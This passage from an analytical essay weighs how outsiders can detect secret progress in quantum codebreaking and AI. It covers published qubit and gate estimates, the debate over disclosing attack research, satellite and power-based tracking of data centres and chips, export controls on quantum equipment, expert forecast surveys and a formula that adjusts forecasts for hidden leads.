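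Others soon published better circuits. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, describe a public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to shrink the point-addition circuit. A circuit's score is its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, so lower is better. Google's best score is about 2.99 billion. By 26 July the contestants had reached 1.50 billion, but the rules made their task easier by supplying one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas a real attack has to select that point in superposition. The team adapted the winning circuit to do this with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates, which gives a score about 35% below Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both this paper and the one that announced Google's hidden circuits.

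Chinese state programmes have paid for open research on the same problem. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) acknowledges grants from the Innovation Program for Quantum Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Despite China's growing secrecy, some of its researchers evidently still publish ways to attack encryption. The paper does not show what other Chinese teams may be withholding.

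### Whether to publish attack estimates

Gidney concluded that Google should return to open publication. He argued that announcing a secret solution attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. His last reason was personal safety, since a zero-knowledge proof hides the method but identifies the people who know it, and if working codebreaking machines existed, someone might use violence to make them talk.

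In late 2025, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that researchers would eventually stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break real encryption, and said that they might already have stopped. He compared the situation with 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and sent the result to the British authorities instead of a journal.

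Aaronson reconsidered after another group lowered the estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA in February 2026. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger told him that her field had debated for decades whether to publish such findings and had decided in favour, often after a waiting period of about 90 days. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson accepted that researchers should probably disclose such results. He recognised that criminals might one day run published circuits on quantum computers rented over the internet, but publication also clearly warns everyone to change their encryption. When he returned to the wartime comparison after Google's announcement, the security experts he most respected rejected it. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he reports their advice as "the answer is that you publish".

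Heninger's precedent doesn't fit perfectly. A 90-day delay is useful when a company can repair its software in that time, but it would make little difference to a change of encryption that takes many years. Withholding the circuits for the whole changeover would require keeping a secret for years, and Google's lasted 63 days. Publishing only the computing resources needed for the attack did still warn defenders.

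PostQuantum agrees that open publication is better for defenders, but expects company lawyers and security officials to draw the opposite lesson from the same events and conclude that partial disclosure failed. Google gave outsiders an exact target, a trail of earlier papers and the assurance that a solution existed. A laboratory that announced nothing would give them neither the target nor the assurance, so complete silence might work better.

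This argument is partly right, since Google's announcement clearly encouraged others to search. But silence would not have removed the earlier papers that contained the main idea, and other teams were also interested in the problem. Trail of Bits mentions another compact method for the resource-intensive division step, by Han Luo and four colleagues, that appeared within days of Google's announcement. They had presumably started before it. Complete silence would probably have given Google more than 63 days, but it could not have stopped others from having the same idea.

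### What silence is worth as evidence

If laboratories chose complete silence, outsiders would struggle to notice. PostQuantum points out that a laboratory that found nothing and one forbidden to speak leave the same published record. Silence is evidence of a hidden result only if a successful laboratory would have been more likely to stay silent than an unsuccessful one. The NSA's policy is to say nothing in either case, so its silence is uninformative.

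Gidney's discovery shows how hard it is to interpret a gap in publications, even at a company that usually publishes. He found the more efficient elliptic-curve attack about a year before his June 2026 post, so Google was roughly ten months ahead of the public before it announced anything. He often takes months to write up a result because he moves between projects, and this time there was also a dispute about whether publishing was wise. An outsider who noticed in late 2025 that Google had published no new attack could not have known that one existed. PostQuantum estimates that ordinary publication takes 6 to 18 months, so a lead of that length can stay hidden without anyone deciding to keep it secret.

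A sudden stop in publication in a busy field is stronger evidence, as Flerov recognised when papers on fission disappeared. Papers on quantum attacks have kept appearing. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), which appeared in November, cites another recent estimate of 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates for an attack on the same curve, less than half of Google's lowest figure.

The continuing flow of papers is only limited reassurance, because people can design quantum circuits without a quantum computer. If the companies with the best machines stopped publishing while academics and contest entrants carried on, the total number of papers might hardly change. Analysts would learn more by following each leading team separately, especially if they also checked whether its members were still giving talks and whether they had changed jobs. Even then, a team might have fallen quiet because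 it had moved to another problem. Ivezic, who writes PostQuantum, has heard rumours that companies are withholding results, but says he cannot verify any of them.

### Exaggerated claims

Published claims can also make a programme look more advanced than it is. In October 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese scientists had used a quantum computer to attack military-grade encryption. The researchers, led by Wang Chao at Shanghai University, had factored a 22-bit number on a machine made by the company D-Wave. Users of that machine express a problem as a set of linked qubits whose lowest-energy arrangement represents the answer. The machine is designed to settle into that arrangement and does not run Shor's algorithm.

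A 22-bit number is smaller than 4.2 million, so one of its factors must be below 2,048. An ordinary computer can find that factor almost instantly by trying about a thousand odd numbers. RSA keys in common use are 2,048 bits long. Aaronson notes that machines like D-Wave's can factor numbers of six or seven digits, but says this neither beats ordinary computers nor scales to larger numbers.

The word "military" came from the group's separate research on three small ciphers called Present, Gift-64 and Rectangle. These ciphers have the same general structure as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which governments use to protect secret information. The group had not broken that standard. News reports combined the RSA experiment, the small ciphers and the resemblance to a government standard into one alarming story.

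Quantum computers have factored only small numbers, but that does not show they are harmless. Aaronson compares judging them by this record to asking the physicists of the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. No quantum computer will factor an impressive number until error correction works at scale, but the numbers could then grow quickly. Babbush and colleagues warn that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key may be broken soon after a 32-bit one. Error rates and the number of well-protected logical qubits are therefore better measures of progress than the largest number factored.

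Claims about sensors can be harder to check. In September 2016 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced a quantum radar that had detected a target 100 kilometres away. Reports presented it as a way to find stealth aircraft. A radar of the best-known quantum design creates linked pairs of photons, sends out one of each pair and keeps the other to help it recognise the returning signal among background noise. In theory, this helps at most as much as making the signal four times stronger, which an ordinary radar can do by transmitting more power.

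The announcement gave too little detail for outsiders to tell what the company had built. It described a system that detects single photons, which a sensitive laser rangefinder can also do without linked pairs of photons. The Defense Science Board later concluded that quantum radar would not improve the American military's capabilities. The claim could have reflected a real but modest experiment, a company seeking contracts or an attempt to worry foreign air forces. None of these would justify raising an estimate of Chinese radar capability by much.

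More secrecy would make false claims harder to refute. When researchers published their best results, a company that said it had broken encryption but produced no paper looked suspicious. PostQuantum warns that if people come to expect the best results to be secret, such a company can say that export controls prevent it from publishing.

### Proving a capability without revealing the method

A company in that position could still prove what it can do. PostQuantum suggests asking it to factor one of the large numbers published as RSA challenges. Anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors, and the answer wouldn't reveal how the company found them. Aaronson mentions a precedent from the 1500s, when mathematicians with secret methods for solving equations proved their ability by challenging rivals to contests.

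To show that it can break elliptic-curve encryption, the company could produce a valid digital signature for a key that nobody had given it. The test has to rule out a stolen key. One way is to use a public rule to turn an agreed sentence into a point on the curve, so that nobody knows the matching secret number in advance. If the company finds that number, anyone can confirm it by repeating the point addition. If testers chose a new sentence and timed the company, they would also learn how fast the attack is.

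Such a test is stronger evidence than Google's zero-knowledge proof in one respect. Google proved that it had a design for a machine that does not yet exist, whereas a solved challenge would prove that someone can break a real key now. But it would not show that a quantum computer had broken the key, because a new mathematical method running on ordinary computers would produce the same answer.

Scientists can also prove when they made a discovery without revealing it. As a reader of Aaronson's blog points out, Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as a scrambled Latin phrase and explained it two years later. A researcher can now publish the digital fingerprint of a document and release the document when secrecy is no longer needed. The fingerprint proves that the document existed on that date, but nobody else can tell whether the contents are correct until the document is released.

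These tests can expose a company that makes false claims, but a state with a secret codebreaking machine would have good reason to avoid them, since its targets would change their encryption if they found out. Babbush and colleagues think the first sign of such a machine could appear on a blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency payments. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are in old accounts whose public keys anyone can read, and a thief with such a machine could take them. Even a large transfer wouldn't prove that the machine exists, because the owner might have found a lost key. An intelligence agency would probably leave the coins alone and use its machine to read other people's messages.

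## What chips, power and equipment reveal

Training a leading AI model takes a building full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city uses. Outsiders can look for both without a laboratory's consent. States call their own tools for monitoring others like this "national technical means". People usually associate the term with satellites and signals interception, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also includes customs records, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. Quantum computers leave fewer physical traces, and some of the most important advances in the field leave none.

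### Following the chips

Chips are easier to count than buildings because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier AI chips. A secret AI programme therefore has to get its chips from known producers, directly or through intermediaries.

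The main public count of AI chips is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI uses company accounts, reported prices and press coverage to estimate how many chips each designer has delivered. Most of these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. It then divides the chips among owners, using analysts' estimates and buyers' spending disclosures.

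Koopmanschap and Barten take their totals from this work. Of 20.2 million advanced chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million went to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips would be smaller, because one newer chip can do the work of several H100s.

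Most of the 3.36 million probably have ordinary owners. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures, dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia capacity that Epoch has not assigned to an owner, and Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has yet listed all these owners, but the lack of a full list is not evidence of secrecy.

Sales records can also show the wrong owner, because buyers resell chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch considers any detection rate from 10% to 80% plausible. In one alleged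 case, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

Hundreds of thousands of chips can therefore disappear from the records. But the known cases involve many sellers and separate orders, and none of the evidence shows a single military laboratory collecting the chips.

### Finding the buildings

Knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that identified facilities held only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, a figure from the 2025 version of Epoch's data-centre database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for that database puts its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a possible range of 30% to 79%. The 99 sites it covers can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, and most are in the United States.

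Epoch's coverage tripled in about a year, largely because researchers looked at more sites. The share they have not located is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone is hiding. Epoch prioritises the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

A search for an AI data centre usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a planning document. In one case Epoch's researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land, found several large buildings and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Warehouses can be just as large, but an AI data centre also has cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

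The cooling equipment reveals the size of the operation, because almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, and a model based on hundreds of commercial products gives the heat that each unit can remove. They then calculate

computing power supply = capacity per unit × number of units / overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Other results are rougher, and Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause a much larger error. It once produced an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft site.

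Images taken over several months also show when a site starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips. The researchers judged that one building was operating because cars had appeared outside and its fans had left coloured blurs in the image, a sign that they were turning.

Satellites cannot photograph chips inside buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings. Some large sites are also hard to assess from images. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips.

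Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection much lower, at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a single open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, but a limit in that range is physically plausible because cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres of floor, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. A facility with 1,000 can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

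The 10-megawatt figure applies once an analyst is looking at an image of the right building. Searching a whole country is harder, because even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of factories and shopping centres to check. Epoch acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. An intelligence agency with better satellites and more analysts could presumably improve on both figures, but no public evidence shows by how much.

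### Power, permits and people

Electricity records can draw attention to a building that looks ordinary from above. AI data centres use power day and night, whereas an office uses much less after its staff go home. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power day and night, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough to identify an AI laboratory. Investigators also need the electricity company's records, which a foreign government can get only through cooperation or espionage.

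Permits are often more informative. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators and their capacity. It may also include the owner's name and a plan of the buildings. But publication varies even between American counties, and a government building a secret site could withhold the documents.

Human sources can explain what goes on inside a site. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, guards and engineers, any of whom might talk, as a defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme did. Wasil and colleagues recommend paying whistleblowers and giving them safe ways to report, though a state determined to keep a secret could stop its staff from making contact. A smaller site also employs fewer people who could reveal it.

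These sources are most useful together. A building that resembles a warehouse in a satellite image may still use a suspicious amount of electricity.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

Suppose a state wanted to run 100,000 H100 chips in secret. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. Adding each chip's share of its server's processors, memory and networking brings the power draw to 1,275 watts per chip, or about 130 megawatts in total.

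Other equipment in the computer hall uses a little more power. The cloud company CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. At that rate, the secret cluster would need 147 megawatts for its computing equipment, and the whole site, including cooling, would peak at about 175 to 205 megawatts.

Even the lowest full-server figure is 13 times the detection threshold, so a thorough satellite search should find the site unless the state has disguised it. Concealment can weaken several signals at once, and little public research has tested how well it would work. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000.

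The number of unexplained chips sets a separate limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, which would leave around a million. If *U* is the number of unexplained H100-equivalents, *P* is the most power a site can use without being noticed, and *w* is the power that each H100-equivalent needs, the largest hidden site is the smaller of

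*U* and *P* / *w*

If there are a million unexplained chips (*U*), a hidden site can draw 10 megawatts (*P*) and each H100 needs 1,472 watts (*w*), the site could run about 6,800 H100-equivalents. If concealment raised *P* to 100 megawatts, it could run about 68,000. In both cases the limit is power, not the number of chips. A million H100s in one place would draw nearly 1,500 megawatts, more than Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of. It is very unlikely that anyone could hide such a site, or that one owner has all the unexplained chips.

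The chip limit has other weaknesses. It dates from the end of 2025, and the world's stock of chips has grown quickly since then. It also counts only chips without a known owner, although a government could requisition chips from a company that bought them openly. A secret Chinese programme could draw on China's 1.12 million officially recorded H100-equivalents in this way, as well as any smuggled chips.

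Even so, a hidden site would be small by current standards. According to Epoch AI, the largest cluster in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. Colossus 2 now has 1.475 million. A state laboratory with 100,000 would have about 7% as much computing capacity, so it would be unlikely to hold a hidden lead in general AI. It could still adapt a company's model to secret data or run one for thousands of analysts, which would take far fewer chips.

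### Efficient chips and scattered sites

Newer chips do more work per watt, so a larger cluster can stay below the threshold. Nvidia's B200 needs about 2,080 watts but does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s. Huawei's chips are less efficient. Its Horinger site uses 170 megawatts to provide 81,000 H100-equivalents.

| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents within 10 megawatts |
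|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.47 kW | 147 MW | 6,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 0.83 kW | 83 MW | 12,000 |
| Huawei chips at Horinger | 2.10 kW | 210 MW | 4,800 |

A Chinese cluster of Huawei chips would use about two and a half times as much power as a cluster of smuggled B200s with the same computing capacity. Smuggling would therefore make a secret programme harder to find by satellite as well as in sales records. Better training methods have a similar effect because they reduce the number of chips needed for a given result.

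A laboratory could also divide its chips among several buildings. Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates, which is fastest inside one building, but newer methods reduce the data that distant groups of chips need to exchange. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would add up to the 100,000 in the example. With B200s, each site would need only about 4 megawatts, well below the threshold.

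A laboratory that splits its cluster needs more staff, guards and network connections, and each site is another chance of discovery. If every site had an 80% chance of escaping notice, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty would escape would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But sites of the same design might all escape notice for the same reason, and an investigator who found one would see a small, unremarkable data centre with no sign of the other nineteen.

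Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because the number of chips needed stays the same however many buildings they occupy. Tracking works well for new chips leaving a few known factories, but much less so for the millions already sold.

### What a known building does not show

A military programme may not need a secret building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, and the two often differ. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Anthropic uses it. Cloud companies often keep secret how much of a site each customer uses, so a defence ministry could be a customer without the building looking any different from outside.

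Measuring the site's total power would not expose a customer running a secret project. On the newest chips, computing equivalent to 100,000 H100s needs about 84 megawatts. Epoch's power estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so at a site the size of Colossus 2 the error could exceed 350 megawatts. Even if outsiders knew exactly how much computing the other customers used, they could not tell whether the remainder was a secret project or an error in the estimate.

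Training an AI model produces a distinctive pattern of data traffic, but that traffic stays on the site's internal network. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power measurements could reliably identify the work if the operator tried to disguise it. Inspections could reveal more, but unlike national technical means, they require the inspected state's consent.

When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025, outsiders already knew where the machine was and how fast it ran, but they could no longer see what it was used for. The NSA's large data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, has appeared in public satellite images for more than a decade, and press reports put its power supply at 65 megawatts. If the agency filled it with Nvidia B200 chips and could cool them, that supply would be enough for the equivalent of roughly 55,000 to 65,000 Nvidia H100s. The delivery of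 new servers to an existing building would be much harder to notice than the construction of a new one.

### Equipment for quantum computers

The equipment a quantum computer needs depends on how it stores its qubits. Superconducting machines, such as Google's and IBM's, use electrical circuits that work only at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. Laboratories buy dilution refrigerators to cool them, which work by mixing two forms of helium. Few companies make large ones, so a big order could attract attention.

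Export control lists show which equipment governments consider sensitive. American rules introduced in September 2024 cover refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. This threshold separates smaller research machines from larger ones. A common model from the Finnish company Bluefors removes about 400 microwatts at 0.1 kelvin, and a bigger one removes about 1,000. The rules also cover equipment for testing chips at very low temperatures and some materials for building qubits, including highly purified silicon.

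An order for one large refrigerator is weak evidence of a codebreaking programme, since physicists also use such refrigerators to study materials and search for dark matter. An order for hundreds would be much stronger evidence. Google's attack on elliptic-curve encryption would need just under 500,000 physical qubits, and IBM has cooled more than 1,000 in one refrigerator. At 1,000 qubits per refrigerator, the machine would need about 500 refrigerators. If each used 30 kilowatts, together they would draw 15 megawatts, about as much as a data centre that satellites can detect. If engineers could fit 10,000 qubits into each, 50 refrigerators and 1.5 megawatts would be enough.

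Purchases also reveal less about the states most likely to run such a programme. An American laboratory doesn't need an export licence to buy from an American supplier, and Chinese companies now make their own dilution refrigerators. The refrigerators need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mainly from the decay of tritium, which is used in nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state could therefore supply a secret laboratory from its own stock.

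Neutral-atom machines do not need dilution refrigerators, so the 600-microwatt threshold does not help find them. They use lasers to cool and hold individual atoms in a vacuum chamber, and most of the apparatus is at room temperature. In 2025, Caltech physicists held more than 6,000 atoms in one such apparatus. Oratomic's designs for breaking elliptic-curve encryption need about 12,000 to 26,000 atoms, so a codebreaking machine might fit in an ordinary laboratory.

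Investigators could look for orders of very stable lasers tuned to the atoms that serve as qubits, and of the devices that steer the beams. But laboratories that build atomic clocks and sensors buy similar equipment, and a single computer needs only modest quantities of it. Trapped-ion machines such as Quantinuum's Helios also depend mainly on lasers and vacuum chambers. Computers that use particles of light as qubits can be far more conspicuous. PsiQuantum, for example, plans to cool its machine's detectors with an industrial plant like those at particle accelerators.

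How close a laboratory is to breaking encryption depends on theory as well as equipment. Google's latest estimate cut the number of physical qubits an attack seems to need by a factor of about 20. A laboratory could therefore get closer to the goal without buying anything, and an analyst who compared its refrigerators with the old requirement would overestimate how far it had to go. Oratomic's more compact error-correcting codes also came from theory.

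Control software can also have a large effect. If better calibration halved the physical error rate of a machine already below the error-correction threshold, the formula for logical errors implies that the logical error rate would fall 16-fold at code distance 7. The laboratory would not need to order any new parts, so this would be the kind of invisible progress that Oratomic warned about.

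## How forecasts deal with hidden progress

Forecasters of quantum codebreaking compare the machine an attack would need with the machines that laboratories are likely to build. Secret progress could shrink the machine needed or produce a better machine than any published one. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) states that no cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists, since an attack needs at least half a million physical qubits and the best machines of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200. This reasoning is sound for known machines, but it cannot rule out an unannounced one.

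### The shrinking estimates

Gidney and Ekerå calculated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) that 20 million physical qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each linked only to its neighbours, with one error per 1,000 operations and a round of error checks every microsecond. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Gidney kept those assumptions but lowered the estimate to 897,864 qubits running for just under a week.

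A better algorithm and better error correction contributed about equally to that 22-fold reduction in physical qubits. The number of logical qubits fell from about 6,190 to 1,399, a factor of 4.4, largely because three French researchers had found a way to do the arithmetic approximately. Denser storage and other improvements in error correction cut the physical qubits per logical qubit by another factor of five. The smaller machine would run for much longer, so the total amount of quantum computing hardly changed, from about 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design to up to 6.3 million for the 2025 one. But a smaller machine is easier to build, and an intelligence agency could wait a week for an important key.

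In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, by Webster, Berent and colleagues, lowered the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA to below 100,000, assuming the same error rate and speed. The design uses compact error-correcting codes like Oratomic's, which need links between distant qubits. According to The Quantum Insider's *Q-Day Just Got Closer*, Gidney had seen no way to reduce the number by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions, and nobody has demonstrated the new links at the necessary scale.

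Other 2026 estimates change the type of hardware or the encryption under attack.

| Estimate | Encryption | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Superconducting grid |
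| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 11,961 | 264 days | Neutral atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | Neutral atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour | Cat qubits |

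Commentators who say that the requirement fell from 20 million qubits to 10,000 are comparing different problems on different machines. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter than RSA keys, and breaking one takes 70 to 90 million resource-intensive Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion for RSA-2048. Neutral-atom machines need few qubits but work slowly. Cain and colleagues also describe an RSA attack with 13,255 atoms, but it would take roughly a hundred times as long as the elliptic-curve attack, probably decades.

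*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest RSA figure with a short running time. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to suppress bit flips, one of the two basic kinds of qubit error, so the code has to correct only the other. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips came about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits and would benefit if others thought them promising.

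All these figures describe the best published attacks. They are not guaranteed minimums, as Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. A secret team could therefore need a smaller machine than the table suggests, though it would face the same hardware problems.

Some official figures lag behind even the published research. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still giving Congress an estimate of around 20 million qubits, a year after Gidney reduced it to under a million. Secrecy did not cause this lag. Anyone planning from the older figure would probably improve their forecast more by reading the open literature than by guessing at secret programmes.

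### Asking the experts

The number of qubits needed to break encryption does not show when a machine will have them, so many organisations rely on an annual survey from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body serving the financial industry, and the security company evolutionQ. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, gives the views of 26 experts. On average, they put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15.

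The range between the pessimistic and optimistic averages comes from the width of the answer options, not from disagreement among the experts. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) counted "about 50%" as 30% in the pessimistic average and 70% in the optimistic one, and "unlikely" as 5% and 30%, respectively. Individual experts differed far more than the averages do. In 2024, four of the 32 respondents put the ten-year chance below 1%, while two put it above 95%.

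The ten-year averages in that edition were 19% and 34%, so both rose considerably in a year. In a review of the 2025 edition under the same title, Ivezic (2026) of PostQuantum warns that with so few respondents, two or three people changing their answers could produce a dramatic shift. The arithmetic only partly supports this, because one expert moving from "unlikely" to "about 50%" raises the optimistic average by 1.5 points, and the whole 15-point rise would take about ten such moves. But the survey lost respondents between the two editions, and a change in who answered could have contributed.

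In the key question, experts estimate the chance that a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours "will be built" within periods ranging from five to 30 years. The 24-hour limit excludes some machines that a spy agency would still want. Gidney's 2025 design would not qualify because it takes days, and neither would any neutral-atom design for RSA in the table. The question also leaves out elliptic-curve encryption, which may be broken first.

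The question's wording, "will be built", makes no exception for machines built in secret. Experts who took it literally would include them, while those who extrapolated from published results would not, and the averages combine both kinds of answer. The main questions listed in the 2024 edition did not mention secret programmes, but the 2025 edition included a question on research "under the radar", including work by state-backed laboratories. According to Ivezic, 22 experts answered it, and most thought such research could shift the timeline by two years or more. Six of them, about 27%, thought the effect could exceed three years.

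Those answers concern how large a hidden lead could be, not how likely one is. The experts may also know little about these programmes, since none was based in China and, as Ivezic notes, few came from national laboratories that do classified research. The survey closed before the new estimates of early 2026, so its headline figures also miss some public progress. Its authors declare a commercial interest, because evolutionQ sells protection against quantum attacks.

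Other forecasts have similar limits. Project Eleven (2026), a company that studies quantum threats to blockchains, uses published research to forecast a codebreaking machine in 2033, with alternative scenarios of 2030 and 2042. Niccolo De Masi, the head of the quantum computer maker IonQ, expects one by the end of the current US administration in January 2029, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day*. IonQ has a commercial interest in predicting that quantum computers will soon be powerful.

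### A correction for hidden leads

A forecaster can allow for secret programmes without knowing what they are doing. Let *F*(*t*) be the public forecast, the probability that the open field will have a codebreaking machine by year *t*. Let *p* be the chance that a secret programme is ahead of the open field, and *L* its lead in years. A programme with a two-year lead would reach in 2030 what the open field reaches in 2032. The probability that somebody has a machine by year *t* is then

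(1 − *p*) × *F*(*t*) + *p* × *F*(*t* + *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the public forecast is 10% for 2030 and 20% for 2032, and that there is a 30% chance of a two-year hidden lead. The corrected figure for 2030 is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%, or 13%.

The correction adds *p* × (*F*(*t* + *L*) − *F*(*t*)), so it is larger when the public forecast is rising quickly. Relative to the forecast itself, it is largest in the early years. If the public forecast for 2028 were 2%, the same hidden lead would more than double it, to 4.4%. Secrecy therefore matters more to someone deciding whether a machine might exist very soon than to someone planning for 2040.

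The correction makes only a modest difference to the expert survey. The pessimistic average rises from 28% at ten years to 51% at 15, or about 4.6 points a year. A 30% chance of a two-year lead would therefore add fewer than three points to the ten-year figure. Even if a three-year lead were certain, it would add only about 14 points, less than the 21-point gap between the pessimistic and optimistic averages. The correction might also count some secret programmes twice, because some experts may already have included them in their estimates.

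Choosing *p* is difficult because the usual searches would probably miss a quantum laboratory, so finding nothing barely lowers the estimate. The right value also depends on who the forecast is for. An American agency worried about foreign machines can leave out any NSA machine, while a government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing has to consider American and Chinese machines.

The lead is no easier to estimate, because declassified cases range from no lead to about 16 years and are a biased sample. A single value for *L* also leaves out the possibility of an unusually long lead. Suppose the public forecast is 10% for 2030, 15% for 2031 and 45% for 2035, and there is a 20% chance of a one-year lead and a 5% chance of a five-year lead. The possible one-year lead adds 1 percentage point to the 2030 forecast, and the possible five-year lead adds 1.75. A forecaster who considered only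 the more likely one-year lead would miss most of the added risk.

The formula also treats a lead as applying to the whole task. A laboratory with a secret algorithm three years ahead of the open field may still have to wait for the same hardware as everyone else. Its lead in codebreaking would then be less than three years, and possibly zero.

### Unreleased AI models

In AI, outsiders sometimes get direct evidence of a hidden lead because companies publish results from models that nobody else can use. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to a Retraction Watch report that month. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), writes that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Anyone who had judged the frontier by testing the models on sale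 the day before would have underestimated it.

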